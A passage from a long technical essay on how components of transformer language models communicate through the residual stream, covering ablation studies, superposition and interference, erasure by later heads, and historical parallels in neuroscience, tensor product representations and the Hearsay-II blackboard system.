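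Wang found that communication is long-range, with connected heads typically five layers apart, compared with four for all eligible pairs. This may partly result from the composition score, which Yamagiwa and colleagues found often favours widely separated heads, such as those in layers 1 and 11, much more than the projection kernel does.

Yamagiwa and colleagues judged each measure by how well its highest-ranked pairs picked out heads with known roles in IOI. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.40 in GPT-2 small and the composition score averaged 0.27. The kernel also outperformed the composition score in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. But even a diagram of the kernel's 30 strongest links of each type lacked some known connections. The study supports the claim that weights contain information about which heads cooperate, but it does not confirm Wang's map in detail.

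### Deleting a community and a plane

Wang tested the map by disabling a group of heads. An algorithm sorted the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities according to their connections. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five induction heads. Wang then fed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Fixing the output of each head in that community at its average removed 94.7 per cent of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer, typically removed 1.9 per cent.

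The 1.9 per cent is a weak baseline, because a random set of heads will usually contain few of the five induction heads, which alone account for 60.8 per cent. The other 25 heads therefore add about 34 points, which is still substantial for a grouping based only on weights. Wang reports that the ablation replicates in six models, but these replications come from the same paper.

A second experiment removed directions instead of heads. Wang looked for the ten directions that all the heads and embedding matrices together use most, then chose the two most specific to position. Deleting these two directions from the stream at every layer removed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying benefit in six models. Wang left out GPT-Neo because deleting two random directions already removed 60 to 98 per cent of the benefit there.

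The deletion also made predictions of ordinary text worse. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, where each extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. For comparison, it includes the effect of deleting the two coordinates of the stream with the largest typical values.

| Model | Wang's plane: copying lost | Rise in loss | Two largest coordinates: copying lost | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
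| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 57.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 71.2% | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | −19.0% | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 83.5% | 6.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 36.5% | 8.4 |

A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. After their loss rose by 8 to 10 nats, the Pythia models could have predicted very little, so their failure to copy is almost no evidence of a special channel for induction. The effect was more selective in the GPT-2 models, especially the small and large ones, but even a rise of 1.3 nats nearly quadruples perplexity. Deleting two random directions hardly affected any of the six models. The plane is clearly important, but it looks more like something many components depend on than a private channel.

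### Is room in the stream scarce?

At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 neurons per residual stream dimension in the earlier layers and about 100 in the later ones. Elhage and colleagues argued that these neurons' messages can fit in the stream only through superposition.

Superposition causes interference. Suppose a layer reads one message of strength 1 while m others of the same strength are present, in random directions. In a stream of d dimensions, each of the others adds an error of typical size 1/√d. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is about √(m/d). With 768 dimensions, 8 other messages cause an error of about 0.1, and 77 cause an error of about 0.32. With 768 others, the error is as large as the message. Interference therefore limits how many messages can be present at the same time. Counting all the neurons overstates the demand on the stream, because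 an inactive neuron writes almost nothing.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella's toy model suggests that training can give a feature its own dimension when an attention head uses it, which leaves fewer dimensions for the other features. When 20 features had to share 10 dimensions and there was no attention head, training arranged them in 10 pairs, one per dimension, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. This works well if those two features rarely occur together. When the researchers added a head that used two of the features, those two became perpendicular to all the rest, and the other 18 had to share the remaining 8 dimensions.

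In a trained language model, interference also affects the virtual weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The direct path from current token to next token is a table of 16.8 million weights, but the embedding and unembedding matrices that produce it together contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore cannot set each weight separately, and improving one may make another worse.

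One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model splits into fragments. After "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Anyone reading the weights would see a strong connection that has no use. The model still predicts correctly because other paths outweigh this connection.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out all the connections, about 331 million. They then estimated each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions. For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises when they remove the weight. The "utions" weight was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights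 from "IN".

Large virtual weights can be informative. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed sensibly to fragments of Chinese characters. Across the model, though, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, while the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. A virtual weight is therefore most likely to mislead when its target is never plausible in the contexts where its source is active.

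Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, so deleting interference does not leave a simple circuit. These results show that sharing the stream hurts a trained model's performance, and that training keeps the harm small. The model was very small, with a narrow stream and no normalisation, so they don't show how scarce room is in a large one.

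### Do components clear memory?

If space in the residual stream is scarce, erasing old information should help. Elhage and colleagues found only hints that models do this. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

They measured how much of a component's output b remains in a later stream a with the ratio a · b / ‖b‖². For example, if a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 5), the ratio is 4/4 = 1. If a later head adds (−1.8, 0), the stream becomes (0.2, 5) and the ratio drops to 0.1.

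For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to head 0.2's output, and together they typically removed about 91 per cent of it. To test for cause and effect, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from what these heads read as values, while leaving it in the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the later heads erase the output because they read it.

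Erasure can make direct logit attribution misleading. This common method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to find its effect on each token's score. In a sentence about the top or bottom of a cupboard, head 0.2 appeared to help the model predict "bottom". But the apparent help stayed the same when the researchers gave the head input from unrelated text. Later heads cancel most of what head 0.2 writes, so most of the effect that the method measures disappears before the output.

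The experiment shows that later heads erase what head 0.2 wrote, but not that they do so to free memory. Showing that would require evidence that later components reuse the cleared directions. Head 0.2's contribution to the tested words also hardly depended on the text, so the later heads may be cancelling a near-constant rather than an old message. Janiak and colleagues limit their claim to one head in one model.

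Other evidence is less direct. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B often write vectors that point partly opposite to the existing stream, as erasing layers would. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a finding that the stream's length grows exponentially with depth in several models. Layer normalisation divides by this length, so if it doubles, an old message reaches the next layer at half its former strength. This suggests that a model can let old messages fade without erasing them, which weakens the argument that scarcity must produce dedicated erasers.

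### Do single coordinates matter after all?

In GPT-2 small, coordinates 447 and 138 of the residual stream typically have much larger values than we would expect from a random orientation, even though the rotation argument implies that no coordinate should be special. Researchers call these outlier dimensions. Wang found that deleting the two largest coordinates raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.8 to 8.4 nats, while deleting two random directions raised it by at most 0.2.

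Wang also compared the plane of these two coordinates with the plane in which the stream varies most on ordinary text. In five of six models, the two planes nearly shared a direction, with a cosine of 0.93 or more, whereas two random planes in 768 dimensions would be almost perpendicular. So trained streams do line up with some of their coordinate axes.

This does not refute the rotation argument, because training can still depend on the axes. In 2023 Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed this dependence to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately. On its first step, Adam moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. A gradient of (1, 1) therefore gives a step proportional to (1, 1), with length 1.41 times that amount. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 0), so only one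 coordinate moves and the step's length equals that amount. Training in rotated coordinates would therefore produce a different model.

The 2021 claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis is true of the architecture but not of trained models. The exceptions are a few very large coordinates, which give no reason to expect that each of the other coordinates has its own meaning. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced signals that lay along the singular vectors of attention heads, which need not match the coordinate axes.

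### More than one stream

Another way to test for scarcity is to widen the stream without adding computation. In 2024 researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which keep several copies of the stream side by side. Each layer takes a weighted sum of the copies as input and adds its output to each copy with learned weights. A small matrix also mixes the copies. With four copies of 768 dimensions, the model stores 3,072 numbers per token, but its layers stay the same size.

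The researchers reported that a language model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, trained 1.8 times faster with this design. Learned weights on a single stream brought no benefit, but using two or four streams did, which supports the idea that extra bandwidth helps. But extra streams also give the training signal more routes, which the researchers said they aimed to improve, so the gain can't be attributed to bandwidth alone.

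Free mixing also removes the protection that plain skip connections provide. If each mixing step enlarges the signal by 10 per cent, 60 steps enlarge it about 300 times. DeepSeek's manifold-constrained version of 2025 prevents this by requiring the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Mixing then only averages the copies, and any product of such matrices has the same property. This change addresses stability, so its success is little evidence about whether a single stream is too small. A more direct test would measure whether the copies carry different messages, and whether components erase less when they have more room.

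## Was communication through subspaces described before 2021?

Elhage and colleagues were not the first to describe separate messages in separate subspaces. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how to add several items into one array of numbers and read each of them back. In 2019 neuroscientists reported that one area of the visual cortex influences the next through what they called a communication subspace. A full precedent for the 2021 account would need four things:

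1. Each message lies in a few directions of a larger space.
2. The receiver responds only to those directions.
3. Many senders and receivers share one medium, and every sender adds to it.
4. The network's weights are enough to work out the channels, without recordings of its activity.

The first two requirements are easy to meet, since any linear connection will do if its matrix has a lower rank than the dimension of its input. The last two are harder to meet. In a transformer, heads in every layer share a single stream, and virtual weights give the strength of each direct connection.

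### Two directions between visual areas

The brain's primary visual cortex, V1, is densely connected to a neighbouring area, V2. In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) asked whether V2 responds to every change in V1's activity or only to some. They recorded from 88 to 159 neurons in V1 and 24 to 37 in V2 at the same time, in three anaesthetised monkeys. Drifting stripes appeared on a screen at eight orientations, 400 times each. The researchers subtracted each neuron's average response and studied the remaining fluctuations between repetitions.

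Ordinary linear regression predicts the activity of each V2 neuron as a weighted sum of the activity in V1. Suppose there are three V1 neurons, and the weights for two V2 neurons are (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0). The predictions for both V2 neurons then depend only on the total activity of the first two V1 neurons. If V1's activity changes from (2, 3, 1) to (4, 1, 7), that total is still 5, so the predictions don't change. Only the part of V1's activity along one direction, (1, 1, 0), affects them. Semedo and colleagues used reduced-rank regression, which finds the best weights that use no more than a chosen number of such directions. According to the tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), this method is now the most popular way to estimate communication subspaces.

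On average, 2.2 directions of V1 activity predicted V2 activity about as well as a regression with no limit on the number of directions. The researchers also used the same V1 neurons to predict a separate group of V1 neurons, matched to the V2 group in number and firing rates. This took 3.5 directions, even though the two relationships were about equally strong. V2's fluctuations had more dimensions than those of the V1 comparison group (about 5.0 versus 3.7), so simpler activity in V2 does not explain the difference. The researchers found a similar low-dimensional structure between V1 and another visual area, V4, in awake animals.

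The V1 neurons explained only 15.2 per cent of the fluctuations in V2, but this figure may be low partly because the electrodes reached only a small sample of V1. Even in a simulation with no noise, regression explained only 19 per cent when 100 neurons were recorded from a population of 1,000. Sparse data can also hide weak directions, so the true channel may have more than 2.2 dimensions. The estimate within V1 had the same problem, so the difference between the two estimates is more reliable than either one alone.

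The strongest patterns of activity in V1 were not necessarily the ones that mattered for V2. The same was true of the inhibition signal that Merullo and colleagues later traced in GPT-2.

Byron Yu, one of the study's leaders, went further in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), suggesting that V1 could have a different subspace for each area it sends signals to, so that information about colour might go to one area and information about movement to another. This is very close to the 2021 proposal that layers send different information to different layers. Yu also said that the subspace depends on "how the weights of the connections are configured", but his team had estimated it from activity and had no table of the weights to check it against.

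Regression also can't establish that V1 caused the activity in V2. The regression compared activity in the two areas at the same moment, so a match could come from V2's feedback to V1 or from input that reaches both. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026) uses the same method but the more neutral name "additive interaction subspaces". Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested causation by briefly silencing one visual area while recording from another. Each area affected the other, but the influence depended on context and changed quickly, whereas a virtual weight is fixed after training.

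The biggest difference from a transformer is that V1 and V2 have their own neurons and don't add their outputs to a shared vector. In later recordings, signals from V1 to V2 used different activity patterns from signals from V2 to V1, which suggests that several channels can coexist.

### Motor activity that muscles ignore

The connections between neurons change too slowly to switch communication on and off within a fraction of a second. The brain therefore needs another way to keep a signal from reaching its target. Kaufman and colleagues (2014) proposed one for the motor cortex, which is active well before a movement begins.

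*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Monkeys saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it. The researchers recorded from the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, a neighbouring area that helps to prepare movements. During the delay, the activity of neurons in both areas depended on the direction of the coming reach, but the muscles did not respond. The standard explanation was that this activity was a version of the movement signal too weak to move the arm.

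Kaufman and colleagues argued instead that the changes cancel out. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons, one can rise by 3 while the other falls by 3 and the muscle receives the same total. They called patterns that leave the muscles' input unchanged output-null, and patterns that change it output-potent. They identified the output-potent directions by finding which patterns of cortical activity best predicted muscle activity. During the delay, activity stayed largely outside those directions. They also found evidence of the same mechanism between the premotor and primary motor cortex, where the receiver is another group of neurons. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* (2013) had already raised this possibility as an alternative to neurons that act as gates.

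The evidence can be disputed. Lebedev calls the model novel but says it appears to contradict some earlier results. A linear map from cortical activity to muscle activity is also an approximation, because cortical signals reach the muscles through the spinal cord.

The map is exact if researchers build it themselves. In the experiments behind *Constraints on neural redundancy* (2018), recorded brain activity moved a cursor through a known matrix B with 2 rows and 10 columns. The ten inputs summarised the neurons' activity and the two outputs were the cursor's velocity. B leaves 8 of the 10 dimensions without any effect on the cursor, and one can calculate them from B alone:

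B(x + y) = Bx for every y with By = 0.

A head's value matrix discards directions in the same way. The cursor therefore meets the fourth requirement, but it is a single artificial receiver, and its output goes only to the animal watching the screen.

In 2023, *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* noted that nobody had yet built a concrete network that used communication subspaces to perform a cognitive task. The paper presents one, built by hand with low-rank connections between two simulated brain areas.

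### Binding and retrieving items

Neither cortical example has many senders adding to one medium. That idea appeared much earlier in connectionist theory, which models thought with networks of simple units. Smolensky's tensor product representation lets a network represent a structure, such as who did what to whom, in a single pattern of activity. It stores pairs of vectors, one for a role, such as "subject", and one for its filler, such as "dog".

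To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table, f rᵀ. The memory is the sum of these tables, added entry by entry, as *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018) describes. Multiplying the memory by a role retrieves the filler:

(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ) r₁ = f₁(r₁ · r₁) + f₂(r₂ · r₁).

If the roles have length 1 and are perpendicular, the result is exactly f₁. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) describes this kind of addition as lossless.

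For example, let the first role be (0.6, 0.8) with the filler (1, 2), and the second role be (0.8, −0.6) with the filler (5, 0).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Second pair | (4, −3) | (0, 0) |
| Memory | (4.6, −2.2) | (1.2, 1.6) |

Taking the dot product of each row of the memory with (0.6, 0.8) retrieves the first filler. The first row gives 2.76 − 1.76 = 1 and the second gives 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. The role (0.8, −0.6) retrieves (5, 0) in the same way.

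The memory resembles a residual stream more clearly when written as one vector, (4.6, −2.2, 1.2, 1.6). Retrieving the first filler then means taking the dot products of this vector with (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). These two vectors are the rows of an input matrix, like the 64 rows of a head's value matrix, and they are also the columns of the output matrix used for writing. Each role has its own two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional memory. The virtual weights between a writer with role r and a reader with role s are r · s times the identity matrix, so the reader receives everything if the roles match and nothing if they are perpendicular.

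The roles don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose the second role is (1, 0). Reading with the first role then returns (4, 2), because the result includes 0.6 times the second filler. But the vector (0, 1.25) has a dot product of 1 with the first role and 0 with the second, so reading with it returns exactly the first filler, (1, 2). *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) explains that such a vector exists for every role as long as the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The reader in the earlier example of tilted heads used the same method.

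Smolensky's tensor products come closest to a full precedent. The main difference is that Smolensky proposed a way to represent structures, with roles that a designer can choose, whereas Elhage and colleagues analyzed trained weights to work out which components could communicate. Tensor products also assume that all fillers share a common format, as *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) points out. Attention heads don't have to share a format, and their subspaces can differ in effective size and overlap only partly.

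Tensor products also need a lot of space. Binding a filler of 100 numbers to a role of 100 numbers takes 10,000 entries, and binding it to two such roles at once takes a million. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (1995) keep the memory as short as the original vectors by using circular convolution, which adds up the entries of the table f rᵀ along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) shows that every binding operation compatible with addition, including circular convolution, is a linear function of the tensor product.

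With the role (0, 1, 0), circular convolution moves each entry of the filler one place to the right, so (2, 0, 0) becomes (0, 2, 0). With the role (0, 0, 1), it moves each entry two places, so (0, 3, 0) becomes (3, 0, 0). The memory is the sum of the two shifted vectors, (3, 2, 0). To retrieve the first filler, we move every entry back one place, which gives (2, 0, 3). The 2 is back in its original position, but the 3 is left over from the other filler. Plate used long random vectors, for which such leftovers resemble noise, and then looked up the known filler closest to the result.

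Plate's method generally spreads each item over the whole vector, so items don't have subspaces of their own, and the method is closer to superposition. In a transformer, each head writes to a small subspace, as in Smolensky's method, but the stream has a fixed width, as in Plate's, so the subspaces have to overlap.

### Subspaces that researchers read

By 2019 researchers were also finding subspaces inside language models. They used linear probes, simple linear models trained to predict some property of a text from a network's internal vectors. John Hewitt, who later questioned how much the stream's linearity matters, developed a well-known example with Christopher Manning. Their structural probe looks for a matrix B such that

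‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

matches the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree, where h_i and h_j are the network's vectors for the two words. In "dogs chase cats", each noun is one step from the verb, and the nouns are two steps from each other. If B maps "chase" to (0, 0), "dogs" to (1, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1), the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, as required. B can have far fewer rows than the vectors have dimensions, in which case the information about grammar lies in a small subspace.

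A probe meets the first requirement, but the information it reads goes to the researcher. The probe is trained on labelled sentences, and it can succeed even if no later layer of the model uses the directions it finds.

Related methods remove information. If a probe detects some property along a direction w of length 1, subtracting (w · h)w from each vector h leaves nothing along w. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2 and the edited vector is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to w. Researchers can repeat this until a new probe can't detect the property. If they put the edited vector back into the model, the later layers receive it in place of the original. A change in the output suggests that the model used the removed directions, but it doesn't show which component wrote to them or which one read from them.

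Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017, also wrote that multiple heads let a model attend to information from different "representation subspaces". A head's weights define these subspaces, so the statement meets the first two requirements and suggests the fourth. But it concerns what heads can read, not messages between heads in different layers.

| Candidate | Few directions? | Selective receiver? | Shared additive medium? | Channels from weights? |
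|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 to V2 | Yes | Yes, in the fitted model | No | No |
| Motor cortex to muscles | Yes | Approximately | No | Only for an artificial cursor |
| Tensor products | Yes | Yes, with suitable roles | Yes | Yes, given the roles |
| Holographic representations | No | Approximately | Yes | Yes, given the roles |
| Linear probes | Yes | Only the researcher's probe | Yes, in a network with a running sum | No |

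None of these candidates describes heads in different layers exchanging information through subspaces that their weights define. But they are a few prominent examples, not the result of a systematic search of the literature on attention heads, so an earlier description may well exist.

### Resemblance and influence

No known document shows that any of this work influenced the channel idea. The text of the 2021 paper doesn't discuss communication subspaces, Smolensky or Plate, though it may cite them by number alone.

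Elhage and colleagues mention the many probing studies of BERT's residual stream, so they knew that researchers could find linguistic information in it. They say that their own work has more in common with research on attention heads, partly because they preferred studying mechanisms to "top-down probing approaches".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does name sources for some smaller borrowings. It traces the term "skip-trigram" to the "skip-gram" of Mikolov and colleagues, and credits Kobayashi and colleagues with recently introducing one way of displaying attention patterns. If Elhage and colleagues had knowingly taken the channel idea from neuroscience, one might expect a similar note. But "subspace" is an ordinary term in linear algebra that needs no source.

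Elhage and colleagues' use of tensor products is equally poor evidence of a link to Smolensky. They introduce the notation as standard mathematics for linear maps between matrices. In A ⊗ W_OV, the symbol combines two operations on the stream, whereas Smolensky used the tensor product to combine two pieces of content, a role and a filler.

Influence could also have come through conversation. The paper's acknowledgments list Martin Wattenberg, Jeff Wu and several other researchers whose correspondence clarified the authors' thinking, but don't specify which ideas they discussed. It is at least as plausible that the authors reached the idea independently, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always maps some directions, its null space, to zero. Anyone who asks what one linear component can receive from another, whether the components are brain areas or attention heads, will soon come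 across this null space.

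## How closely does the residual stream resemble a blackboard system?

The classic blackboard system is Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand spoken questions. Its specialist modules communicated through a shared data store, the blackboard, instead of calling one another. Elhage and colleagues describe the layers of a transformer as communicating in a similar way through the residual stream. But Hearsay-II also had a scheduler that chose which module ran next, and a standard transformer has no scheduler.

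### Hypotheses, knowledge sources and a scheduler

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program that must keep many guesses open at once, because the sound is noisy and the rules for interpreting it are incomplete. Each guess, or hypothesis, has a label, a start and end time, a credibility rating from 0 to 100, and links to the hypotheses that support it. For example, one hypothesis might be that someone said "any" between 0.24 and 0.49 seconds into the recording. The blackboard sorts hypotheses into levels, from segments of sound through syllables and words to phrases.

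The modules are called knowledge sources, and the September 1976 version had 13. Each consists of a condition and an action. One, for instance, runs when new syllable hypotheses appear, looks them up in a pronunciation dictionary, and posts words that contain them. The new words may then meet the conditions of other knowledge sources.

Usually, far more actions are waiting than the computer has time to run. The scheduler gives each one a priority and runs the action with the highest priority. It bases the priority on the hypotheses that triggered the action and the changes the action is likely to make. Hayes-Roth and Lesser, who worked on this part of the program, called it an "attentional control mechanism". Erman and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as opportunistic, because the program works wherever its evidence is best instead of following a set order. H. Penny Nii's 1986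 survey of blackboard systems describes the general model with the same three parts: a store, knowledge sources and control.

### One question in 39 steps

One user searching a collection of computer science abstracts asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The recording lasted 2.25 seconds. The numbers in brackets are credibility ratings.

| Steps | What Hearsay-II did |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Divided the sound into segments, grouped them into syllables, and posted 90 possible words. Four were correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". |
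| 6–10 | Built four starting points: "are" at the beginning (97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). |
| 11–13 | Listed the 292 words that the grammar allows after "are", and rejected 277 because of the sound. The best of the rest was "Reddy" (85), and "any" had a lower rating (65). |
| 14–16 | Moved to the end of the sentence, where "Feigenbaum" (80) fitted best before "and Feldman". Gave up on "eight". |
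| 17–25 | Extended this phrase backwards to "any by Feigenbaum and Feldman", then merged it with "are any". |
| 26–38 | Dropped several dozen rivals, tried others such as "are Reddy cited by", and stopped. |
| 39 | Turned the sentence into a database query. |

At step 11, the wrong word had the higher rating. The mistake did no harm because both words stayed on the blackboard until evidence from the other end of the sentence favoured "any".

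Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Its developers tested it on 23 new sentences from one speaker, after tuning it on 20 to 30 others. It produced the wrong query for 9 per cent of the sentences and got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent. Nine per cent is only 2 sentences out of 23, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 and 28 per cent. (No whole number of sentences out of 23 gives 19 per cent, so that figure may come from a slightly different count.)

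In one experiment, Erman and colleagues compared the system with a version that had no scheduler and worked in rounds, checking every condition and then running every action that qualified. The scheduler cut the word-for-word error rate from 48 to 29 per cent and more than halved the processing time. At the lowest levels, however, opportunistic scheduling did harm because ratings there were too unreliable to guide the search, so the final version ran the early stages in a fixed order.

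### The comparison, feature by feature

| | Hearsay-II | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | One blackboard for the whole utterance | One residual stream for each token |
| Contents | Separate hypotheses with labels, ratings and links | A sum of vectors |
| Specialists | Programs that people wrote separately | Heads and neurons that learn together |
| Order of work | A scheduler chooses the next action | The same sequence of layers every time |
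| Changing old entries | Modify, reject or deactivate them | Add a vector that cancels them |
| Stopping | When the search finishes or resources run out | After the last layer |

The two designs are most alike in that modules build on one another's contributions without addressing one another. In Hearsay-II, a knowledge source could use any hypothesis, whichever module had posted it. Likewise, an attention head reads certain directions of the stream regardless of which component wrote there. In HWIM, a rival speech program to Hearsay-II, modules instead called each other directly and passed data in formats made for particular recipients. The transformer is even stricter than Hearsay-II in one respect, because a later layer receives nothing from an earlier one except through the streams. Hearsay-II's word-finding module kept a private list of candidates that it had not posted, and another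 module could search that list.

Training weakens the resemblance because a transformer's components develop their formats together. The designers of Hearsay-II, by contrast, fixed a common format so that specialists in phonetics or grammar could write, test and replace modules independently. By the rotation argument, two models can compute the same function with differently rotated streams, so a head moved from one to the other would read the wrong directions.

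A single residual stream is also a poor match for Hearsay-II's blackboard, which covered the entire utterance and attached times to its entries. The full set of streams, with attention moving content between them, is a better match. Hearsay-II found "Feigenbaum" by working backwards from "and Feldman", but a left-to-right model cannot return to an earlier token and revise its stream, so it has to combine the evidence at a later token.

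The blackboard also stores competing guesses separately. Suppose a model stored "Reddy" along the direction (1, 0) with strength 0.85, and "any" along (0.6, 0.8) with strength 0.65. The stream would hold their sum, (1.24, 0.52), and a head reading along (1, 0) would receive 1.24 instead of 0.85. Hearsay-II could reject one word without changing the other. To remove "any" from the stream, a later layer would have to add −0.65 times its direction, which is roughly what the memory-clearing heads in GELU-4L do. The sum also contains no links between a conclusion and the evidence for it. DenseNet's global state is closer to a blackboard in that it stores each layer's output separately.

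### Can attention or a silent neuron replace the scheduler?

A neuron with a ReLU resembles a knowledge source because both have a condition and an action. The toy transformer's neuron, for example, writes only if the second and third numbers of the stream add up to more than 2. Similarly, an induction head contributes almost nothing unless it finds an earlier copy of the current token.

Opportunistic activation also requires that a module can act whenever its condition becomes true, as it can in a blackboard system. Suppose the toy model's neuron came before its attention head. The neuron would read (0, 1, 0), compute a total of 1, and not activate. The head would then write its 1.5 in the third slot, which would meet the neuron's condition, but the neuron would already have run. The stream would end at (0, 1, 1.5), and the second word would win by 2 to 1.5. In a blackboard system, the head's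 contribution would trigger the neuron, and the first word would win by 3 to 2, as it does in the original order.

Hearsay-II ran its word-predicting module 12 times on the question about Feigenbaum. A transformer runs each component once per token, and a result from layer 20 can reach only higher layers, even at later tokens. The result can get back to the first layer only if the model outputs it as text and then processes that text as input.

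The softmax in attention makes tokens compete for a fixed total of weight, but this competition determines where each head reads, not which heads run. Computing an output also takes just as much work when the result is near zero. Mixture-of-experts models are closer to a blackboard system, because a router picks a few of many alternative MLP modules for each token and skips the others. Even so, the router chooses only among the modules of its own layer, at a fixed point in the sequence of layers.

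The version of Hearsay-II that most resembles the transformer is the one without the scheduler, which ran every knowledge source that qualified in each round. The transformer also has much in common with HARPY, a competing program from the same university that had no separate knowledge sources for words and grammar. A compiler merged the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar into one network of 15,000 nodes, and a simple procedure searched it from left to right for the path that best matched the sound.

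HARPY did better than Hearsay-II on the same tasks and test data. It misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences, against 9 per cent for Hearsay-II, and needed 28 million instructions for each second of speech, against 85 million. Erman and colleagues give HARPY's efficiency as one reason, but also mention its better rules for how neighbouring words run together and more debugging, so the result doesn't prove that a fixed order is better. HARPY is still evidence that people had tried merging specialist knowledge into a single network by the 1970s. A transformer combines that approach with a store to which many components contribute, which HARPY lacked.

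### From blackboards to a theory of the mind

The psychologist Bernard Baars applied the blackboard idea to consciousness in his 1988 global workspace theory, which drew on programs such as Hearsay. In the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The workspace is small, so contents compete for entry, whereas Hearsay-II's blackboard could hold dozens of rival hypotheses.

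In March 2021, nine months before the Anthropic paper described the residual stream as a communication channel, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues proposed a neural network built on this theory. Its modules compete to write to a small shared workspace, which then broadcasts its contents to all of them. That workspace was a new component with an intentional bottleneck, whereas the residual stream was already part of every transformer, and every layer adds to it without competing.

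Goyal's paper does not show who first compared the residual stream itself to a blackboard. The first comparison could have been made in a talk or a forum comment, and dating it would take a much wider search.

Influence is easier to establish for a later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It describes the residual stream as a "shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to", and claims that a small part of the stream's contents acts as a global workspace. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits the global neuronal workspace model of Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with inspiring much of that work. This documents a debt to workspace theory in 2026, but is not evidence of one in 2021.

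### Finding words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues look for directions in the stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they compute the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

which gives the average effect of a small change in the stream at token t on the final stream at the same or a later token t′. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix then gives one direction for each word or fragment in the vocabulary. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so that later layers change nothing.

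The difference shows up in the variant of the toy model where the first word's output weights are (2, 0, 0). The logit lens missed the head's contribution of 1.5 there. If the neuron is active in half of all contexts, the J-lens direction for the first word is (2, 2, 2), and the same contribution gets a score of 3.

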